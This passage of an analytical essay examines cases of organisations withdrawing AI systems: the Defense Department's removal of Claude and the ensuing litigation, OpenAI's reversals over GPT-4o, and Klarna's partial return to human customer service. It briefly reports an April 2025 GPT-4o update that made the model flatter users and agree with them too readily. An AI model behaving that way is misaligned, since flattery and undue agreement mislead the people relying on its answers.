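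In both cases, Anthropic was fighting the label and its effect on other customers, not the department's right to stop using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Hegseth had announced a ban on all business with Anthropic, but the government retreated from this in the California court, where its lawyers said contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

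Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national-security officials supported the request in a brief, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he gave reasons for it (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

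The removal has held so far. Two days after that filing, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when the interviewer asked whether the department used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for war, supply-chain activities, or the tasks Anthropic refused. His answer was narrower than the October announcement. In May he had treated Mythos, an Anthropic model good at finding security flaws, as a separate matter, so the department may still have some use for Anthropic outside the ban.

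### What the department lost, and what it gained

There is little public evidence about the quality of the replacement models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he was defending his own policy and gave no test results. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison does not show that the replacement models were worse.

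Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic estimates its losses from missed business in the billions of dollars. No court has confirmed this estimate.

It is also unclear how far the new suppliers solved the original problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's defence contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. These are close to the two limits that Anthropic wanted. The wording may differ in ways that matter, and the department may trust OpenAI more to accept its reading of the contracts. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, trains its models and can update them. If Lin was right that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, changing developers did little to reduce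 the risk that the D.C. Circuit described.

The department did gain from having several suppliers, because if it has a dispute with one, it can move work to another it has already approved. It will keep this advantage only if staff continue to use more than one model.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Three days later, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day, and it did not bring the update back. The previous version was a well-tested fallback because hundreds of millions of people had been using it the week before.

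When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. GPT-5 did better on most standard tests and could serve everyone, so by those measures it was ready to replace GPT-4o. Many users disagreed, because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer style, had built their work around it, or had become attached to it. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, promised that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and within a week it was again available to them by default.

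This reversal does not show that GPT-5 was incapable of the work. A technical fault on the first day made GPT-5 look worse than it was by sending some questions to a weaker version, though demand for GPT-4o continued after OpenAI fixed the fault. OpenAI could still withdraw the old model, but chose to restore it because doing so cost little and customers were angry. It could bring GPT-4o back quickly because the model was still running for software developers, who pay for the models separately and had never lost access.

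Altman promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That figure understates how many people wanted to use it, since free users could not choose it and GPT-5's successors were the default. Two weeks' notice was still better than none, because users could save their instructions and compare other models with GPT-4o before it was withdrawn.

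In both the August episode and OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023, the people making the decision had not found out whether others would accept the replacement. The resemblance is limited because GPT-4o's users could complain or cancel a subscription, but could not take OpenAI's staff and computing power elsewhere. Acceptance would be easier to test for an AI system than for a chief executive, because a company can let some customers try the new system first and ask whether they would miss the old one.

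### Klarna and the cost of rebuilding a staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the usual example of a company that replaced people with AI and changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

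Klarna did not withdraw its AI assistant, which went on handling about two-thirds of enquiries. It added people to help customers whom the assistant served badly, recruiting them through a small pilot scheme for remote workers who could choose their hours. Klarna also still had human agents working through outside contractors, so it already had a human workforce to build on.

Klarna could rebuild slowly because the AI kept doing most of the work. An organisation that had lost confidence in its system and switched it off would need all the replacements at once. Even with experienced colleagues returning from other jobs, the hypothetical insurer's staff could not keep the backlog within its limit, and recruits from a pilot scheme would take longer than those colleagues to become useful. Klarna's experience therefore supports keeping some people in practice, but it does not show how long a full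 replacement takes.

### How much these cases can support

None of these withdrawals was reversed for lack of a capable replacement. The Defense Department delayed removing Claude, partly because it had no substitute ready, but it completed the removal. OpenAI restored GPT-4o because customers preferred it. A developer may also suspend a system, repair it and switch it back on, which would not show whether a substitute existed.

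The withdrawals of Claude, the faulty update and, in August 2025, GPT-4o are too few to show that missing substitutes seldom matter. If 63% of all withdrawals were reversed for lack of a substitute, three chosen at random would include no such reversal about 5% of the time, so these three cannot rule out a rate that high.

The public cases are a biased sample, because newspapers report on withdrawals that involve famous companies, lawsuits or angry customers. An insurer that quietly switches the model handling its claims makes no news, so the public cases probably exaggerate how disruptive a withdrawal usually is. On the other hand, they leave out organisations that have lost confidence in a system but keep it because nobody else can do the work. The same gap weakens the evidence about chief executives.

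The Claude case is the most useful of these because the department wrote the lack of an alternative into its rules. It shows that a large organisation with ample money and clear authority can remain dependent on a system it has decided to remove. It cannot show how common this is, and the war, the lawsuits and the hope of a settlement all affected the timing. A better test would compare many organisations that had the same reason to withdraw a system, such as a fault in one widely used model, and record which already had a working alternative. If readiness matters, the organisations with an alternative should stop using the faulty model sooner than the others.
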